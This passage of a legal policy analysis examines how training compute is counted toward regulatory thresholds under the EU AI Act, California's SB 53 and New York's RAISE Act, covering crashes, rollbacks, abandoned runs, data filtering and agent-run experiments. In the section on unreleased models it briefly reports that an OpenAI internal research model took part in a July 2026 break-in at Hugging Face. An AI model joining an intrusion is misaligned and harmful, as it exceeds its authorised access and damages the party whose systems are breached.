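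The 10^26 test in the same definition had no similar limit. The more natural reading is that both tests measured the same training, since they appeared in a single clause about a single model, although one could argue that legislators who wrote "final training run" only for cost meant the operations to cover more. The difference would have mattered only to a model whose final run cost more than $100 million but took fewer than 10^26 operations. If a chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, $100 million buys about 7.2 × 10^25 operations, so the dispute would concern final runs between that figure and 10^26.

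The New York bill did not originally contain the words "final training run". In the State Senate's first print, from March 2025, compute cost covered compute "used in training a model", which is open to the same argument as California's wording. Large developers would have reported their total compute cost to the attorney general every year, and a fine could have reached 5% of that total for a first violation and 15% for later ones. A broad count would therefore have raised the maximum fine as well as bringing in more companies. The bill that passed set fixed maximum fines and used the narrower definition of cost.

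The two states were still far apart in December, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) shows. The law firm listed the same 10^26 threshold for both, but it mentioned fine-tuning as part of the count only for California and described New York's scope in terms of compute spending.

Hochul had signed the bill on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, became law on March 27, 2026. It replaced the cost test, the separate rule for distilled models and the phrase "final training run" with California's definition, including the list that starts with the "original training run". Large developers are now defined by annual revenue of more than $500 million rather than by spending on compute. The amendment also moved the effective date from 90 days after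 the original bill became law to January 1, 2027.

| Text | Threshold | Cost test | Work named in the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations | None | None |
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | 10^26 operations | Over $100 million | None for the 10^26 |
| RAISE Act, first print (March 2025) | 10^26 operations | Over $100 million | For cost, compute "used in training a model" |
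| RAISE Act, as signed (December 2025) | 10^26 operations | Over $100 million | For cost, the final training run |
| SB 53, and the RAISE Act as amended | 10^26 operations | None | Original training run and later modifications |

New York's legislators removed words that clearly excluded experiments, which could give the broad reading some support. But those words were part of a cost test that they dropped entirely, and the change has a simpler explanation. As Cooley observed, the new definition is nearly a copy of California's, and most of the amendment served to bring the two laws into line. Legislators who replace a whole definition to match another state's are not necessarily rejecting each phrase in the old one.

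The text of New York's amended RAISE Act supports the narrow reading slightly more than California's statute does, because its operative sections contain no instruction to interpret the law liberally. Those sections use "including but not limited to" in a provision on extra reporting requirements, so a reader can draw the same contrast with the bare "shall include" as in California. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the count as the original training run plus later modifications and does not suggest that it includes anything earlier.

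### Who could clarify the rule

California's Department of Technology must recommend, by January 1, 2027 and every year after that, whether and how to update the definition of a frontier model. Under the act, only the Legislature can change the definition, although Curl wrote that the department "can update" it. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered, but legislators removed that power while narrowing the bill to meet objections.

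The California Department of Technology has not indicated its view on experiments. Its page on this task, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, repeats the statutory definition without interpreting it. The department invited public comments until June 1, 2026. As of August, the state's register of agency reports listed no report as filed under *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

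Several of the criteria that SB 53 tells the department to consider favour leaving experiments out. Under the statute, the department should prefer definitions that are simple to apply and that outsiders can verify. An outsider who knows a model's size and the amount of its training data can estimate the compute behind its weights, but cannot similarly estimate how many test models came before it. The department should also aim to let developers know early whether the law will cover them. This criterion favours leaving experiments out less clearly, because most small experiments are over before the large run begins.

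*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues on putting SB 53 into practice, includes the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. In November 2026, the Governor of California announced further recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), including mandatory standards, emergency shutdown powers and independent testing through all stages of training, development and deployment. If the Legislature adopted the testing recommendation, outside testers could examine a developer's work before the final run without anyone having to count the operations it used toward a total.

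A federal definition could also change the answer. Congress has not enacted one, although the White House has urged it to override state AI laws. If Congress did, California's Department of Technology would have to align its recommendations with the federal definition as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow.

New York's Department of Financial Services has the most direct power to clarify the rule, because a new office within it will administer the RAISE Act and may adopt regulations to implement it. No California agency can do the same for the definition in SB 53. The New York office could explain by regulation that the "original training run" excludes sweeps and ablations, or set out when a discarded version counts. It could not rewrite the definition, and a court might reject a regulation that stretched the word "trained" too far. From 2028 the office will also publish an annual report that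 can recommend changes to the act.

The office could learn how companies count compute even without a regulation. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and the office decides what the statement contains beyond a few required items. It could ask for each model's estimated compute and the work behind the estimate. The answers would show how developers above the threshold treat their experiments. But a developer that stays below the threshold by leaving its experiments out would have no frontier model to disclose, so the office wouldn't learn how it counts.

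Any New York decision would be binding only in New York, but a California court or agency could find it persuasive because the wording is the same. Other states may also have reason to consider it. Illinois, for example, has also enacted a law on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

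## What happens when a large run fails, restarts or is abandoned?

Long training runs often break down. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 chips, and the run failed 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours (sam.onl, 2026). An older Meta model, OPT-175B, needed 35 manual restarts in two months on about 1,000 chips. Erben and colleagues put the rate of hardware failures on a 100,000-chip cluster at about one every 30 minutes.

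Neither the European Commission nor the two state legislatures explicitly addressed crashes, rollbacks or restarts. In most cases, though, a developer can find the likely answer by tracing the released weights back to their random initial values, because compute used along that path counts and most other compute doesn't.

| What happens | EU guidance | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| The run crashes and resumes from a checkpoint | Lost steps probably out, but not named | Unclear |
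| Engineers roll back and discard steps | Discarded steps probably out, but not named | Unclear |
| The developer starts again from random weights | First attempt out if only people learned from it | First attempt probably out |
| An aborted run's weights start the next model | In, up to the checkpoint that the developer reuses | In |
| The developer abandons the run for good | Counts toward no later model if only people learned from it | Probably counts toward no later model, but may affect the developer's status |

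### Crashes and rollbacks

If a run crashes 800 steps after its last checkpoint, the chips perform those steps twice, and only the second pass contributes to the released weights.

Under the European Commission's general rule, a provider counts compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Training steps that are lost in a failure and then repeated contributed nothing the first time, so the lost steps should not count. None of the Commission's listed exclusions fits them exactly. The closest is for recomputing activations, which also repeats a calculation without adding to the model's capabilities.

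The Commission's wording gives some support for counting the 800 lost steps. It wants providers to include any compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model", and it treats a model as the same model from the start of the large pre-training run. The lost steps did update that model's parameters, even though the crash erased the updates. But the Commission introduces this requirement with "in particular", as an instance of its general rule about capabilities, so it would be odd if the requirement covered work that left the capabilities unchanged.

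A rollback differs from a crash because the engineers may learn something from the discarded steps, for example that the learning rate was too high. The exclusion for lessons learnt by humans should then cover what those steps contributed. So a provider has a reasonable case for leaving out rolled-back steps, but the Commission has not said whether it agrees, and a provider just below 10^25 FLOP can't assume that it does.

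The expert study by Erben and colleagues partly supports the same conclusion. The main rule they propose, which concerns updates to the final model, would exclude steps that a rollback erased. But they also advise counting "the final training run", which could mean every step of the run.

The American wording gives more support for counting these steps. Both state laws include "computing for the original training run" in the total, and steps that the chips performed during that run and later repeated literally fit that description. The argument against counting them is that the definition concerns the computing that a model "was trained using", and the lost steps had no effect on the released model.

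Counting everything that belongs to "the run" also means treating two nearly identical cases differently. If a team rolls back from step 80,000 to step 1, it is arguably still in the same run, so all the discarded steps count. If it goes back to step 0 and draws new random weights, it has started a new run, and the old steps probably don't count. A rule based on surviving weights avoids this inconsistency, which is a good reason to prefer it in California and New York too, though no court or agency there appears to have considered the question.

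Crashes alone usually account for little compute. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures in Llama 3's training reduced chip utilisation by only about 1%. On a run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, that is about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, and some of it was presumably idle time, when the chips performed no operations. Recovery can also be routine. The open project Marin began training its 32-billion-parameter model on chips that the cloud operator could reclaim at any time, and recovery from these interruptions was nearly automatic, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025).

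Some steps never change the weights. Marin adopted a technique from OLMo, another family of open models, in which the software skips unusually large updates. By then, the chips have already done most of the computation for that step. In principle a skipped update resembles a lost step, but a developer that multiplies the number of steps by the tokens per step will count it without noticing.

### New starts and reused weights

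*The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how Hugging Face started training SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, over again after 1 trillion tokens. The loss curve had looked fine, but the model scored worse on tests than the team expected, with results like those of its smaller predecessor, SmolLM2, at similar points in training. The cause was a bug that left half of the weights improperly initialised when the software split the model across chips. Continuing the run would probably have produced a model no better than SmolLM2 at almost twice the training cost.

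The finished model trained on 11 trillion tokens, according to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025). By the usual estimate, that took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, and the false start took another 1.8 × 10^22, or 9% more. The false start led the staff to fix the bug, but its weights did not carry over, so its compute does not count under the EU guidance. Counting it would not change SmolLM3's classification, because the finished run alone is above the Commission's 10^23 rule of thumb for general-purpose models. But for a company whose finished run took 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a proportionate false start would push the total past 10^25, to about 1.04 × 10^25.

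In California and New York, the released model has its own "original" training run, separate from the first attempt. Like a small test model, the first attempt had its own weights, which the developer threw away. Someone could still argue that the first attempt is literally the "original" run.

In Marin's training, the weights did carry over. After about 70,000 steps, the loss began to jump uncontrollably. The team went back to the checkpoint at step 80,000 and first rebuilt the optimiser's running statistics, which guide each update, then tried a different optimiser. Neither fix worked, and the team discarded both attempts. It then added a normalisation step to the model's attention layers and loaded the weights from step 80,000 into the new architecture. The loss recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and the jumps disappeared.

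The first 80,000 steps had used 2.679 trillion tokens, or about 5.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Because the team reused the weights from those steps, all of this compute counts toward the final model's total under the European Commission's rule on pre-existing weights. The attention layers had to relearn much of what they did, but the Commission does not reduce the count when later training largely overwrites the weights. If the team had started again from random weights, the total would have excluded this compute.

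The state laws lead to the same result whether or not the checkpoint was already a foundation model. If it was, the later training is a "material modification" of a "preceding foundation model", and the total includes both stages. If it was too unfinished to qualify, the later training continued the original run, so the total still includes both.

Near the end, the Marin team discarded another large piece of work, a final stage called Bison that it had trained from step 160,000 on 1.074 trillion tokens. The training data included test questions from a mathematics benchmark, and the software had shuffled the data badly. The team went back to step 160,000, fixed both problems and trained a replacement stage, Mantis, on the same number of tokens.

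Marin reports 6.437 trillion tokens for the final model, excluding Bison and the failed rescue attempts. That corresponds to about 1.24 × 10^24 FLOP, and including the discarded work would add about 17%. The EU guidance appears to exclude the same kind of work, although the team was documenting its training, not reporting compute for legal purposes.

An engineer could accurately call Bison a discarded branch, a failed experiment or a rollback of 32,000 steps. If rolled-back steps counted in California but discarded branches did not, the compute total would depend on which term the developer used.

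### How the measuring method can decide the question

A developer may never consciously decide whether to count discarded steps, because its measuring method can decide for it. Suppose a company trains a dense model with 200 billion parameters. The finished weights come from 8 trillion tokens of training, but crashes and rollbacks made the chips process another 0.5 trillion tokens whose updates did not survive. A formula based on the tokens behind the finished weights gives

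6 × (2 × 10^11) × (8 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP

The company's records also show 7.08 million chip-hours, or 2.55 × 10^10 chip-seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and ran at 40% of that speed:

(2.55 × 10^10) × 10^15 × 0.4 = 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP

The discarded 0.5 trillion tokens account for the whole difference. The European Commission accepts both methods, and the two results differ by well under its 30% margin, but only the second is above the threshold.

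Even the hardware method can give the lower figure. If the engineers calculate utilisation from the 8 trillion tokens that survived, they get about 37.6% instead of 40%, and the total falls back to 9.6 × 10^24 because it no longer includes the wasted steps.

The Commission's formulas don't settle whether discarded computation counts. The general formula uses the number of passes "made during training", which seems to include passes that the developer later discarded. The shortcut for language models uses the number of training tokens. In one worked example, a model trains on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, and the Commission counts about 10 trillion tokens. So repeated tokens count when the developer repeats them on purpose and every pass shapes the final weights. The example doesn't cover repetition after a crash.

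Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware method, because it is simple and reveals less about a company's training techniques. They acknowledge that it cannot show what particular operations were for. For very large clusters, they suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole run, since logs for each chip would be unwieldy. A developer that followed this advice would probably count its rolled-back steps, even though they also recommend leaving out discarded branches. They warn more generally that excluding specific techniques makes compute harder to measure.

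It also suggests, as a partial remedy, that providers list their expected rate of hardware failures among the assumptions behind an estimate. A regulator could then see roughly how much repeated work the estimate includes. A developer could also log the first and last step of every rollback and calculate the total with and without the repeated steps. Marin's public records nearly allow this. Such a log would be at least as useful in California and New York, because neither state prescribes a measuring method or allows a margin of error.

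### When does starting a run make someone a "frontier developer"?

An abandoned run may bring its developer under the American laws even if it adds nothing to any other model's total. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to reach the threshold. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition.

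A frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and no such model exists on the first day of a run. Under a literal reading, nobody could be a frontier developer until some model had passed the threshold, and a run that stopped at 3 × 10^25 would not affect its developer's status.

That reading makes the words "intends to use" almost redundant, because anyone who met the definition would normally have used the computing power already. Courts usually try to give every part of a statute some effect, so the better reading is that a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. The California Department of Technology has been told to aim for definitions that let developers know early whether the law covers them. This gives that interpretation some support, since knowing early would matter less if the status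 could only begin late in a run.

Lawyers have written little about this mismatch. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) repeats the words "initiated the training" without addressing whether a frontier model must already exist. The firm advises developers approaching frontier scale to prepare for compliance well in advance, which is sensible under either reading.

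On the better reading, whether a company remains a frontier developer after abandoning a run depends on how much compute the run used. Suppose a company with no other frontier model plans a run of 2 × 10^26 operations and gives up at 3 × 10^25. It was a frontier developer during the run because it intended to use enough compute, but it stops being one when it gives up, because it has neither used that much nor still intends to. If it gives up at 1.2 × 10^26 instead, it has used enough and remains a frontier developer even if it never releases the model. Neither statute ends the status after a certain time.

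A run that ends in unusable weights may be an exception. A foundation model must be "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks", and a model whose training has gone badly wrong may not be. If the last usable checkpoint came at 9.8 × 10^25 operations and the run failed at 1.02 × 10^26, the company could argue that it never had a frontier model.

Separate failed runs also don't add up to one frontier model. A company that starts twice from random weights and stops each time at 6 × 10^25 operations has used 1.2 × 10^26 in total, but neither set of weights was trained with more than the threshold of 10^26. The company would have been a frontier developer during each attempt only if it intended that attempt to exceed 10^26.

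Even when the status applies early, most of the duties have little practical effect until a frontier model exists. The transparency report is due at deployment, and incident reports concern the developer's frontier models. A large frontier developer must also publish a safety framework that covers the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. A company starting its first run of this size has good reason to have a framework ready. But if it stopped the run early without having published one, the Attorney General would have trouble showing which frontier model the framework should have covered.

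California's whistleblower protections are different because they depend on the employer being a frontier developer. Suppose a safety employee reports a serious danger in the third week of a run, and the company fires the employee for it and abandons the run a month later. On the better reading, the employee could still sue, because the company was a frontier developer when it retaliated. On the literal reading, the company could argue that it was never a frontier developer because no frontier model had ever existed.

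In New York, the definition will also affect when a large frontier developer must file its disclosure statement and start paying a share of the new office's costs, because the developer must do both before it may "develop" a frontier model in the state. Read literally, the definition could let a company complete most of its first frontier run before filing anything. The better reading is that the company should file before starting the run, and it might then owe a share of the office's costs even if it later abandons the run.

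### Stopping a run after notifying the European Commission

In the EU, the two-week period for notifying the European Commission can begin before training is complete. The Commission considers it enough that the provider can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to exceed 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues think a developer typically has enough certainty once it has committed the chips. Their estimates of when that happens range from a few days to four weeks before training.

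Suppose a company expects a model to take 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, notifies the Commission, and stops the run at 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The notification was correct when the company sent it. But the presumption in Article 51(2) depends on the compute "used" for training, and the extra duties begin only when the model meets the condition for classification. They never begin for this model unless the Commission designates it on other grounds.

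The Commission has not explained how to withdraw a notification when a run ends before reaching the threshold. Its guidelines describe how a provider can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and how it can ask for a reassessment six months after the Commission designates a model. Neither procedure fits such a run. The provider would presumably write to the AI Office to say that training had ended. The guidelines set out no penalty for a forecast that proves too high, but failing to notify can lead to a fine, so an unsure provider has good reason to notify.

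If the company later reuses the stopped run's weights, the 6 × 10^24 FLOP is added back to the count, and another 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP of training would take the model over the threshold. The Commission would probably treat the result as the same model because it comes from the same large pre-training run. This could be true even if the company changed the architecture, as Marin did. Starting again from random weights would be a new pre-training run, with its own compute estimate and notification.

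### Large models that never reach the market

If a company abandons a run after it passes 10^25 FLOP, the model meets the numerical condition, but the research exception in the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model may apply until the company places the model on the market. The Act also defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market. If a company trains a model, studies it and deletes it, neither the model nor the company seems to meet the Act's definitions.

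Taken literally, though, the research exemption would cover every model until its release, so no one would have to notify before training ended. That would contradict the Act's explicit provision for early notification. In its transitional guidance, the European Commission expects notification from companies that are training or planning a model above the threshold "with a view to placing the model on the market". This suggests that the exemption covers a model the company never means to release, but doesn't excuse a company from notifying about a planned product that is still in training.

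If the company gives up its plan to release the model, there is no longer a reason to treat it as a future provider. A company that had already notified the Commission could then argue that the model has become a research model and that its duties have ended. This is the most coherent reading of the texts, but the Commission has not confirmed it. It would need a limit, or a company could announce that it had shelved a model, avoid the duties for a year, and then release it. If the company did release the model, all the compute behind its weights would count, including any used while the model was supposedly only for research.

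The Commission considers even an unreleased model to be placed on the market if the company's internal use of it affects people's rights in the EU or is essential to a product or service that the company offers to others. A company that abandons a planned release but uses the model to run part of its paid service could therefore still be a provider.

OpenAI's internal research model, which took part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, could be treated differently in Europe and California. Whether the AI Act covers it depends largely on whether OpenAI used it only for research or also for processes essential to its products. In California, a model can count as a frontier model whether or not it is released. If this one took more than 10^26 operations to train, OpenAI would have to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using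 it internally, normally every three months. OpenAI would have to publish a transparency report on the model only if it deployed it.

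## Do experiments count when their results feed directly into the final model?

The EU guidance addresses the lessons or reusable weights that an aborted run usually leaves its developer. Many experiments instead produce a list of approved documents, a recipe for mixing data, or a setting that one program passes to another. The exclusion for compute that helps a model "only through lessons learnt by humans" is hard to apply to these outputs, because it does not plainly cover an experiment that also contributes in another way or that no person learns from. The European Commission's general rule then applies, and it counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

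The cases below are ordered roughly from clear to hard. "Stated" means the guidelines give the answer, "implied" means the answer follows from their wording with little argument, and "open" means a provider and the AI Office could reasonably disagree.

| Case | What reaches the final model | Relevant part of the EU guidance | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer reads a sweep | A setting that a person chose | Lessons learnt by humans | Out (implied) |
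| The team averages ablation models into the final weights | Weights | Merged weights | In (stated) |
| Software selects data by the model's current performance | A choice of texts | General rule | In (implied) |
| A trained classifier filters the data | A choice of texts | Auxiliary models; general rule | Training it out, running it in (both implied) |
| A proxy model computes the data mixture | A list of proportions | Auxiliary models | Open, probably out |
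| Software reads a sweep and no one looks | A setting that a program chose | No exclusion clearly fits | Open, probably out |
| AI agents run the research | Code, settings and recipes | No exclusion clearly fits | Open |

### Lessons and weights

In an ordinary sweep, a person reads the results and picks one number, such as a learning rate, to use in the final run. It shouldn't matter how much software helped. If a program recommends a rate and the engineer accepts it, the engineer has still learned which rate works best, though perhaps not why.

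Compute spent on ablations clearly does count when the resulting models are merged into the final model. Suppose a company fine-tunes eight copies of a base model on different data to compare them, then averages all eight into the model it releases. Erben and colleagues note that merging parallel branches is standard at some providers. The compute that trained the eight copies counts because their weights became part of the released model, even if the staff also learned from comparing them.

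This case can be harder when software chooses which copies to merge. In one method, a program adds models to the average one at a time and keeps each only if the new average scores better on a test. Suppose the base model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, each of eight copies took another 1.5 × 10^23, and the program keeps five. The total is 9.75 × 10^24 if only those five count and 1.02 × 10^25, which is over the threshold, if all eight do.

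The rule on merged weights covers only the five merged copies, so the three rejected copies probably don't count. Discarded synthetic samples count because the developer needed them to make a selection. Someone could argue the same for the rejected copies, but the Commission applies that reasoning only to data.

### Choosing the training data

Some training software chooses data during training. It measures the model's loss on a batch of candidate texts and trains only on those the model seems to have the most to learn from. If it scores five candidates for each one it keeps, scoring takes about 10 operations per parameter for every token used in training, while the training itself takes about 6.

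The European Commission does not mention selecting data by the model's current performance, but the general rule covers it and no exclusion fits. Erben and colleagues call this active learning and list it among the processes that count, because the selection suits that model at that moment and has little value for another.

Reinforcement learning often includes a similar step. The model attempts each task several times, and software drops the tasks on which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, since these leave nothing to compare. The dropped attempts are text the developer generated for training and then discarded, so the rule on discarded synthetic data fits them well.

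It is less clear whether compute used to filter data before training counts. A developer might have a large model grade half a million web pages for quality, train a small classifier to imitate the grades, run the classifier over the whole collection, and use its scores to choose which pages the final model trains on. The research group Epoch AI, writing with policy staff at Google DeepMind, cites this kind of filtering as an example of compute that current counting rules may miss.

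The EU guidance probably treats training the classifier differently from running it. The exclusion for auxiliary models should cover training the classifier, since it also covers training a reward model. But it does not cover running the classifier, which contributes to the final model's capabilities. Running it isn't "purely diagnostic" either, because its scores on trillions of tokens directly determine the training data rather than teaching researchers something. The general rule therefore implies that the compute used to run the classifier counts. Erben and colleagues would leave it out, because they exclude all data preprocessing.

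Whether this matters depends largely on the size of the classifier. Scoring 50 trillion tokens with a 100-million-parameter classifier takes 10^22 FLOP, or 0.1% of the EU threshold. An 8-billion-parameter classifier would take 8 × 10^23 FLOP, or 8%. If several models train on the same filtered collection, the full scoring compute appears to count toward each model's total under the Commission's wording.

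If a model rewrites the pages instead of scoring them, its output is synthetic data, which the guidelines cover explicitly. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that generates the reasoning steps for a basic maths problem. Other generated material is harder to classify. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, used models to build practice environments for post-training, including tool descriptions, tasks and grading rubrics. The tasks enter training as text, so the rule on synthetic data fits them. A rubric affects only an attempt's score, so the compute used to write it counts only under the general rule.

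The expert study and the Commission differ most when other developers could reuse the selected data. To train the open model Tülu 405B, the Allen Institute for AI collected answers from several models, had another capable model grade them, and trained on pairs of better and worse answers. Erben and colleagues leave out the generation and grading, because the results could help train any model. They count the training and the calculation of the probabilities that an earlier version of Tülu assigned to each answer, because those probabilities are useful only for training Tülu. Together these took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP. Under the Commission's rule, generating the answers would count too, including answers the developers did not use, unless the data was publicly accessible.

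### Proxy models that compute the mixture

Software can also decide how much of each kind of text a model sees. In DoReMi, a method that Xie and colleagues published in 2023, two small models set the proportions for a large one:

1. The developer sorts the data into domains, such as web pages, code and scientific papers, and trains a small reference model on a starting mixture.
2. The developer then trains a second small model, the proxy. At each step, software measures how far the proxy's loss in each domain exceeds the reference model's. A large gap suggests that the proxy can still improve there.
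3. The software gives more weight to domains with large gaps. If a domain has weight w and gap g, its new weight is proportional to w × exp(ηg), where η controls how fast the weights change.
4. When the proxy's training ends, the software averages each domain's weight over all the steps. The large model trains on data sampled in those proportions.

The main experiment used data from 22 domains, so only 22 numbers passed from the small models to the large one. The small models had 280 million parameters each and the large one had 8 billion. If all the runs are the same length, the method adds about 8% to the compute for the large model.

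The exclusion for lessons that humans learn fits poorly, because a developer can use the 22 numbers without looking at them. The exclusion for auxiliary models fits better, since nearly all of DoReMi's compute goes into training two helper models. However, the European Commission's examples are reward models and value functions, which guide the main model while it trains, whereas DoReMi's proxy model is used only before that training starts.

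A provider should also avoid reading "auxiliary" too broadly. If it meant any model trained to improve another, it would cover every sweep and ablation, and the exclusion for human lessons would be almost redundant. A narrower reading would cover only models whose results feed automatically into the main model's training. That would include DoReMi's proxy without making the other exclusion redundant. On this reading, the proxy's compute doesn't count, but the AI Office could disagree.

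The AI Office's April 2025 draft would not have settled whether DoReMi's compute counts. DoReMi comes before the large pre-training run, like the work the draft excluded, but it also feeds directly into training, like the work the draft counted. Erben and colleagues' test more clearly excludes the compute, because the data mixture does not depend on the final model's current state.

### When software picks the setting

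Suppose a program runs the learning-rate sweep. It trains 40 small models, selects the rate with the lowest loss, and starts the large run with that rate. An engineer would have chosen the same rate, but here no person has learned anything. On its plain wording, the exclusion therefore doesn't apply, and all 40 runs count.

This outcome is odd, because the developer could reverse it by having an engineer read the results before the launch, with no effect on the model. The April draft excluded hyperparameter tuning regardless of who or what did it, and nothing in the final guidelines suggests that the Commission meant to start counting automated sweeps. The exclusions are also only examples, so the AI Office could exclude this compute by analogy, and probably would. A provider just below the threshold would still be wise to have someone read the results and to keep a record of that review.

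Automated tuning inside the main run is a more serious problem. Suppose every thousand steps, software makes four copies of the model, trains each with different settings, keeps the best and deletes the others. Training the copies that were kept might take 4 × 10^24 FLOP, while training all the copies takes 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

Tracing the weights back to their starting point, as with a rollback, would leave the deleted copies out of the count. But the exclusion for human lessons would not help the provider, because no one studied those copies. The expert study by Erben and colleagues could support either side. It excludes discarded branches but counts computation that creates inputs specific to the model's current state, and a setting chosen by testing it on the current weights arguably qualifies. The AI Office would also have more reason to object than with an ordinary sweep, because three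 quarters of the compute is in dispute.

### Where discarded samples become a failed experiment

The compute used to generate synthetic samples counts even if the developer discards them, but the compute used for failed experiments in generating synthetic data does not. Both rules could apply when a developer generates a large batch and keeps very little of it.

Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters generates 2 trillion tokens, which takes 4 × 10^23 FLOP. If the company filters the tokens and trains on the 1% that remain, all 4 × 10^23 FLOP count. If the filter keeps nothing, the company can call the batch a failed experiment and count none of it. Read literally, the guidelines count the whole batch if the company keeps even one sample. A company whose total is otherwise 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP would cross the threshold by keeping 20 billion useful tokens, and could stay below it by deleting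 them.

A better test is why the developer generated the text. If the text was a candidate for the training set, rejecting it is part of selecting the data, whether the filter drops one document or a whole batch. If the developer wanted to find out whether a recipe worked, and planned to produce the training data separately, generating the text was an experiment. In the earlier example of a company with ten recipes, small test batches would not count, while the pool of 4 trillion tokens would count in full. The Commission has not adopted this test, but it fits both of the Commission's examples and removes the incentive to delete good data.

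The test also applies to successful pilots, which the Commission's example of experiments "that fail and whose results are discarded" does not cover. If the staff find that a recipe works, delete the pilot text and generate new text with the same recipe, the pilot contributed only a lesson, so the general phrase in the exclusion covers it. If the company instead adds the pilot text to the training set to avoid wasting it, the compute used to generate that text counts.

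One weakness of a test based on purpose is that a company can later describe its purpose in whatever way suits it. The size of the batch is better evidence, because a company rarely needs a trillion tokens to find out that a recipe is bad.

### When AI agents do the research

An AI agent can propose a change to the training method, write the code, run a hundred ablations, interpret the results and add the change to the recipe for the next model. The developer then uses the resulting code, settings and recipes to train the final model, much as it would if people had done the research.

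The exclusion's wording does not plainly apply if no person learned from the experiment. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which concerns a different set of duties, lists the words' ordinary meaning and their purpose among the common guides to interpreting such texts. Here, the two lead to different readings.

On the literal reading, an AI agent is not a human, so the exclusion does not cover what the agent learns, and the compute counts under the general rule. Because of the word "only", the compute also counts if an agent reports a finding to the staff and builds it into the recipe itself, since the finding did not reach the model only through people.

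The main difficulty with the literal reading is that it sets no clear limit on which computation counts. The agent's own computation also contributed to the final model, so it would count. If an agent with 500 billion active parameters processes 2 trillion tokens while planning experiments and reading results, it uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP, not including the ablations. The computation an AI model used to write any of the training code would count for the same reason. A provider would have to log most of its internal use of AI and work out which later models each part had helped.

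On the purposive reading, the exclusion covers compute that produces only knowledge, and not compute that contributes weights or data to a model. The word "humans" then merely describes who usually held that knowledge when the Commission wrote the guidelines. An ablation produces the same finding whoever reads it. The April draft gives this reading some support, because the AI Office left out research and development before pre-training regardless of who did it. Erben and colleagues' test also does not depend on who learns from the experiment.

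But the threshold's purpose can also be a reason to count these experiments. The threshold is meant to identify models with the most advanced capabilities, and a company that uses 10^25 FLOP on automated research might get such a model from a final run well below the threshold. The European Commission's 2026 report also considers two general principles of EU law. Proportionality weighs against making providers log every agent's work, but *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should have practical effect, could weigh against an exclusion that grows as machines do more of the research.

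The purposive reading is stronger for ordinary ablations, because hardly anyone could carry out the count that the literal reading requires. But the purposive reading gives no reason to exclude an agent's work that becomes training data. Suppose a company trains its next model on transcripts of successful research by agents. If the transcripts are private, they are synthetic data like any other, so the compute used to generate them counts, including the compute for transcripts that the company discards. The ablations that the agents ran along the way probably still don't count. Although the transcripts would be of little use without the ablations' results, the European Commission's rule on synthetic data covers only "the forward passes used to generate the data".

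Many experiments run by agents may satisfy even the literal wording, because a person reads the agent's report and approves the change. The guidelines don't specify how much that person has to learn. An engineer who studies the results for a day has clearly learned a lesson, but one who approves forty changes in a morning may not have.

On November 16, 2026, the AI Office presented the AI Act's advisory forum with a review of technological developments, including the automation of AI research and development, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission has promised to revise its guidelines when technological change makes that necessary, but it does not appear to have explained how to count experiments run by agents.

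### The same cases in California and New York

California's definition of a frontier model counts computing that belongs to the "original training run" or to a later modification of the model. It doesn't mention lessons or humans, so it doesn't matter whether an engineer, a program or an agent reads the results. On the narrow reading, which is the stronger one, sweeps, DoReMi's two small models and ablations run by agents don't count because they train other models. The same will be true in New York when its amended act takes effect.

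Filtering is a closer case. The California Legislature included computing "for the original training run" in the total, and "for" could cover preparing the run's data. But computing for a run normally means the computing that the run itself uses, and scoring web pages does not train the released model. Filtering therefore probably doesn't count, and the same argument would exclude generating synthetic data before the run. Selecting data during the run does count, because the model scores the candidates as a step in its own training.

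The California statute also lists reinforcement learning, which includes generating attempts, so discarded attempts probably count there as they do in the EU. For synthetic data generated before training, a Californian developer has less need to distinguish discarded samples from failed experiments, because neither counts on the narrow reading.

Merged ablation models count toward training compute in California if they share a base model. The fine-tuning of each copy is a modification the developer applied to "a preceding foundation model", and the released weights contain the results of all the fine-tuning. The act does not address averaging models that had separate original runs, but each of those runs helped train the released weights, which is a good reason to count them all.

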